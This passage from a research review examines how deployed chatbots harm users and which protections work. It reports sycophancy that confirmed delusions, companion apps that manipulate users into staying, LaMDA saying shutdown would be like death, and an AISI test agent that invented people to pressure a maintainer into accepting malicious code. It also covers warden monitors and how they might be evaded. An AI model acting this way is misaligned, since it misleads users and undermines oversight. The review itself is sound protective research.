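If researchers found no cases in a group of that size, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 350. The leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users, so such a result could not rule out as many as 2 million cases among them, though the real number might be zero.

Kalla's low average is therefore reassuring about elections, which depend on what large numbers of people do, but much less reassuring about the worst outcomes for individual users. To find harm that rare, researchers need records of very large numbers of conversations, or reports from the people harmed and those who treat them.

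## Deployed chatbots: usage data, clinical cases and accounts of first encounters

Accounts by individuals are much older than any large record of conversations. They go back to Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which he described in print in 1966. A decade later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She had watched him work on it for months, so she knew it was only a program.

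### What people brought to the conversation

ELIZA had no facts, opinions or aims, so anything private in that exchange came from the secretary. Later systems contributed much more to their conversations, but the people who wrote about them also contributed a good deal.

Google engineer Blake Lemoine discussed religion and personhood with LaMDA and came to believe it was sentient. LaMDA wrote that it was a person and that being switched off would be like death. In the transcript he released in June 2022, Lemoine raised the subject by saying he assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asking if that was true. A model trained to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to agree with a question like that, whether or not it is true. Lemoine told the Washington Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Google rejected the conclusion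 and dismissed him a month later.

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, tried the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. He talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden, darker part of a personality. The chatbot then told him that he was not happily married (retold in the blog openwiretech, 2026). Roose didn't believe the claim, but he wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. Within days Microsoft limited each session to five questions, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model.

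In *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, blaked (2023), a software engineer interested in AI safety, gives the most detailed account. He had dismissed language models as autocomplete and thought Lemoine had lost his mind. He had recently ended a relationship after a bad year when he wrote a one-line description of a superintelligent girlfriend called Charlotte on the site Character.AI. He talked to the character for several days, sometimes for hours without a break and mostly about philosophy. It asked whether it was ethical to keep it captive for his amusement, and returned to the question when he avoided it. He began planning to train another model on their conversations so that Charlotte could remember him. His attachment ended when he restarted the chat and the character, playing its part differently, described how it manipulated people.

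All four people knew they were talking to a machine, and three of them worked with computers or wrote about them, yet they all responded to the system as if it were a person. The three later systems had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fall in love or plead for freedom, and each of the men had asked for something that such a story could supply. That explains the replies without supposing that any of these systems was pursuing a plan, though the effect on the person was still real.

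These accounts show what can happen but not how often, because ten alarming accounts could come from a thousand users or from a hundred million. A newspaper prints a columnist's conversation because it was bizarre, while people rarely write about an ordinary first chat. Self-selection can also hide harm, because someone whom a chatbot misled without their noticing cannot report it.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

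Unlike personal accounts, *Who's in Charge?* draws on a known total of conversations. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions studied 1.5 million consumer conversations from a single week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks that the paper calls "disempowerment". It then looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

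| Risk | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe risk | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

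The last column also includes conversations with a moderate risk, so its figures are not fractions of those in the previous column. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

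With cases this rare, even a small grading error matters. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean confusing moderate with severe. Other errors push the estimate down. The first filter lost roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to mention it. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

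The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone who had 100 in a year would have a chance of about

1 − 0.99924^100 ≈ 7%

of at least one with a severe risk of false beliefs. The real share of users is probably much lower, because the same few people may account for many of these conversations. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't tell, and for the same reason it can't compare newcomers with regular users.

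In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude most often agreed with what the user already suspected. It seldom invented falsehoods. The next most common problem was unwarranted precision about things nobody could know, such as another person's feelings. In one group of conversations, which typically ran to 30 or more exchanges, users described a glitch or a coincidence as evidence that someone was watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then built on each confirmation. In another group, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. The paper reports that some users sent Claude's words and regretted it, writing "It wasn't me".

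The users generally asked for the verdict or the script and seldom objected to what they got, unlike the unwilling victims in the usual picture of machine manipulation. They are still at risk, because a person who asks whether their suspicion is right may need a different answer from the one they hope for.

Users' ratings were not a reliable sign of the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, risky ones had higher approval, even when the user had apparently come to hold a false belief, presumably because people don't know when their beliefs are false. Approval fell below average only when there were signs of actual harm to the user's judgements or actions, which people often regretted. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the comparison can't show that the risky content caused the higher approval.

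The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the rise. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharpest increase, which may have contributed. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

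### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies that sell AI companionship have a financial reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance because it tried to make the user feel guilty.

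PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's summary refers to "1,200 real farewells", but they came from simulated users of real apps. The test also can't show that a company designed the behaviour. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character may be playing the role its creator wrote. The replies came after only four exchanges, so a newcomer could encounter them on the first day.

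De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

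| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
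| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is roughly the increase in messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds. Losing that much time once matters little, but an app can keep a user longer every day.

The hint worked by making people curious, and those who stayed did not report enjoying themselves more. Many others stayed to be polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 43% of them the person replied courteously, sometimes reassuring Jessie while repeating that they had to go. This looks like the old finding that people are polite to computers, but with a modern chatbot and a measurable delay in leaving.

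In an experiment with 1,160 people, the hint kept people just as long after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect did not depend on an established relationship. The hint was the most effective tactic, but it did not make people significantly more inclined to leave the app or complain about it than a neutral goodbye did. Ordinary market pressure would therefore discourage companies from using the clumsier tactics, but not the hint.

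### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Han and colleagues' test at Meta showed that a model trained on people's approval can learn to seek it. The same thing seems to have happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and bad decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

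OpenAI explained the failure in two public posts. The update had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

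Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which has an interest in describing an accident rather than a choice. But it is specific and unflattering, and it fits the finding that people give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. It doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

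OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, in its own tests using its own prompts, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Some users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI restored it for subscribers within days, which suggests that a developer can lose customers by making a chatbot less agreeable.

The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place eight months after the withdrawn update, mostly with the then recent Claude Sonnet 4.5. They still risked distorting users' beliefs mainly through agreement with those beliefs. The researchers also tested the preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about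 as often as answers chosen at random. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so that goal alone was not enough to discourage the behaviour. However, the prompts were artificial, and the result does not show how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour.

### Delusions that grew in conversation

Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases in which a patient's delusions developed during heavy use of a chatbot.

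- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of confusion and total insomnia. She was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her phone held thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had falsely told her that a boy returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.
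- A man in his 30s arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report that the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.
- A 26-year-old woman came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to unlock. Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply: "You’re not crazy. You’re at the edge of something."
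- A man with no psychiatric diagnosis started by using ChatGPT for his son's schoolwork. He spent the next three weeks convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula, and stopped eating and sleeping properly.

Some of these cases have reached the courts. According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 alleging severe psychological harm. These are allegations, and the plaintiffs have a reason to emphasise the chatbot's role.

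The press usually calls the phenomenon "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025) use the phrase only as a description and do not propose a new diagnosis. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin prefers "AI-associated delusions" because it leaves the cause open, according to a Slashdot summary of his review of media reports. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, he said that the people in an earlier set of cases clearly had delusions but showed none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia. The girl in Aquilina's report did hear voices, so this is not true of every case.

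### Whether the chatbot caused the illness

Surviving messages in the published cases show that chatbots can supply or confirm the content of a delusion. The cases are much weaker evidence that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. The girl also had a cold, a mild fever and a racing heart, and her doctors investigated physical causes. The man in his 30s had taken drugs that can cause mania. Grief and sleeplessness, as well as a chatbot, may have affected the woman who had lost her brother.

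Mental illness may also lead to heavy chatbot use, which would then be an early symptom. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, has a flood of ideas and wants an audience, and a chatbot is available all night. The researcher Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American that AI doesn't create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions. According to Slashdot's summary, many researchers think a chatbot is unlikely to induce delusions in someone who wasn't already vulnerable. But that vulnerability can be impossible for the person or anyone else to detect until something triggers an illness.

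Some cases must be coincidence. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of the 800 million people who use ChatGPT every week would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred reports can't show whether chatbots add to that number, since even 10,000 extra cases a year would be hard to notice without careful records.

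*Playing with the dials of belief*, a 2026 paper by Morrin and colleagues, offers a framework for the harm that does not depend on settling who was vulnerable. It describes a chatbot's behaviours as dials that the developer can adjust, where each setting may strengthen or weaken the user's beliefs. The framework covers delusions that need treatment, as well as the much more common experience of growing surer of something, or feeling that one has had a revelation, without becoming ill. With this framework, experiments could address part of the dispute by testing, for example, whether making a chatbot agree less leaves users less convinced of what they already suspected.

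Others describe the process as a loop. Dohnány and colleagues call it "bidirectional belief amplification", in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other over extended conversations, while the person becomes more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a model's sycophancy and its tendency to state falsehoods. They call their account provisional. *Characterizing the spiral* reviews possible mechanisms and acknowledges that little is known about them.

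The Bayesian calculation for the savings bond shows how such a loop could work. Suppose a man is 5% sure that strangers are watching him, and he treats each agreeing reply as slight evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. One reply makes him 6% sure, and thirty make him 93% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, the true likelihood ratio was 1 each time and he should still be 5% sure. Real people don't update this neatly, but the example shows how a trivial mistake in each exchange can become serious over a long conversation.

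Health records could eventually provide better evidence than single cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder for mentions of AI. The notes came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and ran from December 2022 to April 2026. The paper separates ordinary chatbot use, use that made psychosis worse, and delusions about AI in patients with no recorded chatbot use. Where use made psychosis worse, it distinguishes four roles for the chatbot: setting off symptoms in someone previously healthy, worsening existing symptoms, helping to write the delusional story, and becoming the subject of the delusion. Only the first would make chatbots a cause of new illness. The search depends on clinicians having asked about chatbots and written down the answer, and because it includes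 only patients with a psychotic disorder, it can't give the risk for an ordinary user.

### Whether the first conversation is the dangerous one

Most of these cases involve long use. The girl's messages went back three months, and the mathematical delusion took three weeks. Claude's riskiest conversations often ran to dozens of exchanges, and blaked took days to become attached to Charlotte. For delusions and dependence, the danger seems to build after the first conversation. Barnes also expected sustained contact to matter more than a brief exchange.

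The pattern is less clear than it looks, because long use may be a symptom of illness, as with mania, and because doctors and reporters are more likely to notice a case with thousands of messages than one with ten. It may also reflect how chatbots behave in long conversations as much as it reflects the people using them. Microsoft found that Bing's chatbot strayed from its intended behavior in long sessions, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. A first-time user who talks all night could reach that point in the first conversation.

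Other effects do not require prolonged use. The companion's hint kept people talking after five minutes, and political arguments changed opinions in about 15 minutes. A woman with £5,000 to invest could buy a savings bond after a single conversation about it, though that conversation is unlikely to cause a delusion. The first conversation can also affect whether people return. Those who enjoy being agreed with will presumably come back, but the usage data does not track people from their first visit onward.

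### A maintainer who refused

The people in all these cases chose to talk to a chatbot, but in July 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, approached people who had not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the episode the following month in its *Incident Report*. During a test of computer security skills, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, the volunteer or employee who looked after it, to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

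AISI concludes that the agent used deception as a means of completing its task, which makes this a rare real-world example of manipulation that neither the operator nor the developer requested. The maintainer was in a harder position than someone opening a chatbot, because he or she had no reason to think that a machine was behind the messages. An opinion about AI, whether trusting or wary, therefore could not have helped. It did help that the code was open to inspection, whoever had sent it.

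The incident is weak evidence about everyday risk. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it found unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs. Some of the tasks were also faulty, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI could not establish whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people or thought they were part of the test. AISI was reporting on its own mistake and declined to be interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but it has said it intends to have the evaluation organisation METR review the incident.

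AISI has found no resulting harm. It adds that several cases were close calls in which a vigilant person stopped the agent, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable one.

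## What has been shown to protect people

The maintainer who refused the agent's malicious code could read it. Someone talking to a chatbot for the first time usually has only its messages to judge it by, so researchers have tried giving people something else to go on. Of the things they have tried, a short warning is the easiest to provide.

### A warning four sentences long

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants in the warning groups read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than informing people, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their mind. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed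 one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5.

Across both experiments, the warning cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). People who saw no warning moved an average of 8.42 points towards the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100. A cut of 48.1% would leave

8.42 × (1 − 0.481) ≈ 4.4 points.

This is an illustration, not a measured result. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the differences in points instead of percentages, the warning had an effect of only 2.06 points, probably because the larger housing experiment, where the effect was 1.8 points, has the most weight in that average.

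The percentage could also understate how much the warning protected people. The model usually argued against a person's first answer, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, whatever happens in between. If 2 of the 8.42 points came from this drift, the conversation would account for the other 6.42, and the warning would have removed 4.05 of those, or 63%.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model had been instructed to take. Their attitudes changed 3.50 points less than the control group's, compared with 3.23 points less for participants who received only the general warning. That difference could easily be chance, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from naming the side. If a general warning is enough, a library or a relative could give it to a newcomer without the operator's cooperation.

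The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100 (interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69).

The work has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants had only one conversation each, so it is unknown whether the warning would still work after several. The topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand say the effect may differ for factual beliefs. A much more persuasive model might also overcome the warning. Knowing about the risk did not fully protect participants in the election and conspiracy experiments, who still changed their views.

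### Why knowing the aim changes the message

The theory behind the warning comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Someone with this knowledge recognizes "the offer may be gone tomorrow" as a sales tactic.

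The woman with £5,000 has had decades to learn this about salespeople. In her first conversation with a chatbot, she may not think to apply it, because the chatbot seems more like a reference book than a shop. On this account, the warning prompts her to use what she already knows about selling, without teaching her anything about savings bonds.

In psychology, forewarning means telling people before they receive a message that it is meant to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined several decades of experiments on forewarning. Most compared people who were warned before a message with people who received only the message.

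| Situation | Effect of the warning (standard deviations) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | −0.38 | 17 |
| Topic likely to affect people soon | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic with little or no immediate effect on them | −0.01 | 6 |
| Distracting task between warning and message | +0.20 (could be chance) | 3 |

A negative figure means the warning reduced persuasion. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the warning announced an intention to persuade, the position the speaker would take, or both, which agrees with Orchinik and Rand's result.

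Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people resist by thinking up arguments for their own view and against the speaker's. They are willing to make that effort when a topic matters to them, but distraction stops them. A warning would therefore probably help the woman, whose savings matter to her, but less so if she is hurrying to get to work. When a topic mattered little to people, they tended to shift towards the position they expected before hearing the message, perhaps to avoid feeling gullible if it later persuaded them.

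These experiments were small, averaging about 95 people in the main comparison, and the speaker could not respond to objections. Because forewarning makes people defend their existing opinions more energetically, it can protect mistaken opinions as well as correct ones.

### Naming the machine or naming its purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. This requirement may be useful for other reasons, but it seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion.

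Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by GPT-4o. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

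Other experiments have found that people respond less favorably to arguments labeled as AI-written. In one cited by *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, people judged such arguments less persuasive. But people can rate an argument poorly and still be moved by it, which may partly explain why the findings conflict. In another experiment the survey cites, people who knew an adviser was an AI thought it less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

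*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

| What people saw | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
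| A prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the people who saw only the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. But it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, recognised that they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the directions to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal.

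Under the Bayesian calculation, learning that a speaker is a machine gives a listener little reason to revise s, the chance that the speaker argues only for what is true. Learning that it has orders to argue for one side regardless should bring s down towards zero, so that being convinced is evidence only on points the listener can check. Yet opinions still moved by 6.3 points. Some of the chatbot's facts may have justified a shift that large, or people may have discounted them too little. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

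Those who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the control group and reported arguing back more, rather than resisting by leaving. But the survey required two rounds of conversation, and in ordinary life many people might leave at once. The experiment also tested the purpose, the method and the order to hide the goal together, so it doesn't show which of them had the effect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure is only as reliable as the operator's report, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A fraudster would lie, and even an honest operator could not disclose an aim that no one knew the model had picked up in training.

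### A warning that failed, and one that kept out the truth

The experiment closest to a purchase had a less hopeful result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of eBooks chose a title to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used an AI assistant instructed to promote them.

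Another group was warned that the same kind of assistant would promote some books, and then used it with a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. A simple calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that the warning and labels could have lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by as much as 12 or 13 percentage points, or not at all. Even the larger reduction would remove less than a third of the excess over the 20% expected if people chose at random.

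Disclosure may have worked so much better for politics for several reasons. Little depends on which free book a person picks, and Wood and Quinn found that warnings had almost no effect on low-stakes topics. The readers may also have had no earlier opinion to defend. And a sponsored book can be good, so the label gave them only a weak reason to avoid it. No experiment has yet separated these explanations. The woman has much more at stake than the readers did, but she has no settled opinion of the bond, so it would be unwise to assume that a warning would halve the chatbot's effect on her.

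DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of a warning when an AI tries to correct a person's mistaken belief. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed.

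The strongest version of this message reduced the correction from 1.20 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, or by 28%. Of the people who saw that version, 22.1% gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. The strongest version also slightly lowered people's general trust in AI. Those who saw it stayed engaged, like the forewarned people in older experiments, and wrote and argued more.

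An accusation of political bias is harsher than Orchinik and Rand's warning, so this doesn't show that a neutral warning would do the same harm. Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on an AI that was correcting an error. But if warnings work by making people argue back, that process doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, so some loss of accurate information seems likely. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often the speaker is honest, as it does with refusing all good arguments.

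### Help during the conversation

A warning given in advance covers every reply equally. Some researchers have built tools that watch the conversation and comment on particular replies.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the model's replies and explained what hidden incentive each might serve. These users' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim. This is the largest reduction in any of these trials, but every adviser in the experiment was manipulative, so suspicion was always the right response. In interviews about an early version, 12 people who had tried it said they read the short tags beneath each message but mostly ignored a detailed panel at the side.

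In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in things they had not asked for. Without help, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. Alerts that appeared when a program detected manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to write a response to each alert, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without help. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand had no significant effect either. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so these results do not prove that written responses and briefings are useless.

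Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The alerts seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation themselves.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such help as well as the benefits, because its experiment included honest advisers. In it, 120 people made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, each with an AI adviser. Two of each person's four advisers had a hidden goal. In half of the conditions, people also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private advice.

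The manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. But when the advisers were honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision less often, by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation and reinforced people's worries about the worst case.

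Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulative advisers are. Let m be their share of all advisers, and suppose that a decision lost to manipulation costs as much as a good decision missed. The warden helps on balance if

0.350m > 0.086(1 − m),

which is true when m is above about 20%. If falling for manipulation costs five times as much as missing good advice, the threshold drops to about 5%. These figures are rough because the experiment was small.

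The warden was an older, weaker model than the advisers it monitored. In simulations with models playing the users, even much weaker wardens cut the manipulators' success by about 21 points on average. This is encouraging because the best available checker for a highly capable system may also be weaker than that system. However, the advisers never saw the warden's advice. A system that expected a warden might learn to write messages the warden would not flag. A warden from the same company as the adviser, as in this experiment, could also share the adviser's blind spots.

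### Training people in advance

The psychologist William McGuire suggested in 1961 that exposure to a weakened argument could prepare people to resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. This method, called inoculation, adds an example to practise on to the simple forewarning that persuasion is coming. For chatbots, that might mean showing newcomers a conversation in which a model flatters someone into a bad purchase, and explaining how it did so.

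*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues for this kind of training, on the grounds that people need to experience an AI system's failures as well as hear about them. It cites a 2010 review of experiments, which found that protection extended to arguments the training had not covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

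Researchers disagree about what inoculation teaches. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved people's judgement without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them tell truth from falsehood only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and concluded that the games mostly made players more likely to call any headline false.

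Researchers also disagree about how long the protection lasts. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of one such game lasted for three months when they kept testing the players, but faded within two months when they did not. The tests may have worked as reminders. If so, training would help most shortly before a first encounter, or with regular refreshers. But nearly all of this research concerns headlines, posts and videos, which, unlike an AI system, do not reply. The briefing in *AI Watchdog*, a closer test, had no detectable effect.

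### Precautions for a first encounter

None of these trials asked newcomers to take precautions themselves, so the case for each of the usual precautions relies on experiments about other things or on argument alone.

Delaying a decision has the best indirect support, because most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months in the British experiments. Nobody has measured how much fades overnight, so the benefit of waiting a day is unknown. A buyer would also have to wait before the purchase rather than reconsider afterwards. When Salvi and colleagues told readers which books were sponsored and let them swap their choice for a dollar, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The effect of good advice fades too, so it would help to write down the chatbot's reasons and reread them the next day.

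The Bayesian argument implies that people should check a chatbot's claims elsewhere. They need to because participants in experiments could rarely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The experiments don't show how much checking helps, since participants in the manipulation and quiz experiments could not look anything up. People should also check for what the chatbot left out. If the woman asked the bank only whether the bond pays 4.5%, the bank would truthfully say yes, and she still wouldn't learn about the five-year lock.

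The closest evidence on whether consulting another person helps comes from the warden, a machine that read every message. The woman's brother would hear only her summary, but he knows about the roof, earns no commission and can ask her questions that the chatbot did not raise. Consulting him may therefore help, but this is an argument rather than a finding, and it fails if he gets his opinion from the same chatbot.

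The only evidence for limiting session length comes from case reports of delusions and the companies' own statements about long conversations. A limit might interrupt a developing delusion, but it would do little against persuasion that takes effect within minutes.

Withholding some personal details protects people more than withholding others. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some manipulative advisers the user's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This did not make the advisers significantly more effective, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse in one task to 20 points better in another, so the experiment was too small to settle the question. Personalisation also added very little in the British political experiments. Hiding her age or politics would therefore do very little to protect the woman. Telling a chatbot that money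 is tight is riskier, because models with a hidden sales goal exploited that admission in Jiang and colleagues' tests. She needs advice that takes the roof into account, but she could ask what would happen if she wanted the money back within a year, without saying why.

### Laws and developers' thresholds

All these precautions require effort from the person who knows least about the system. Companies and governments can act earlier. For example, a developer can instruct a model to argue accurately, as in the conspiracy experiments.

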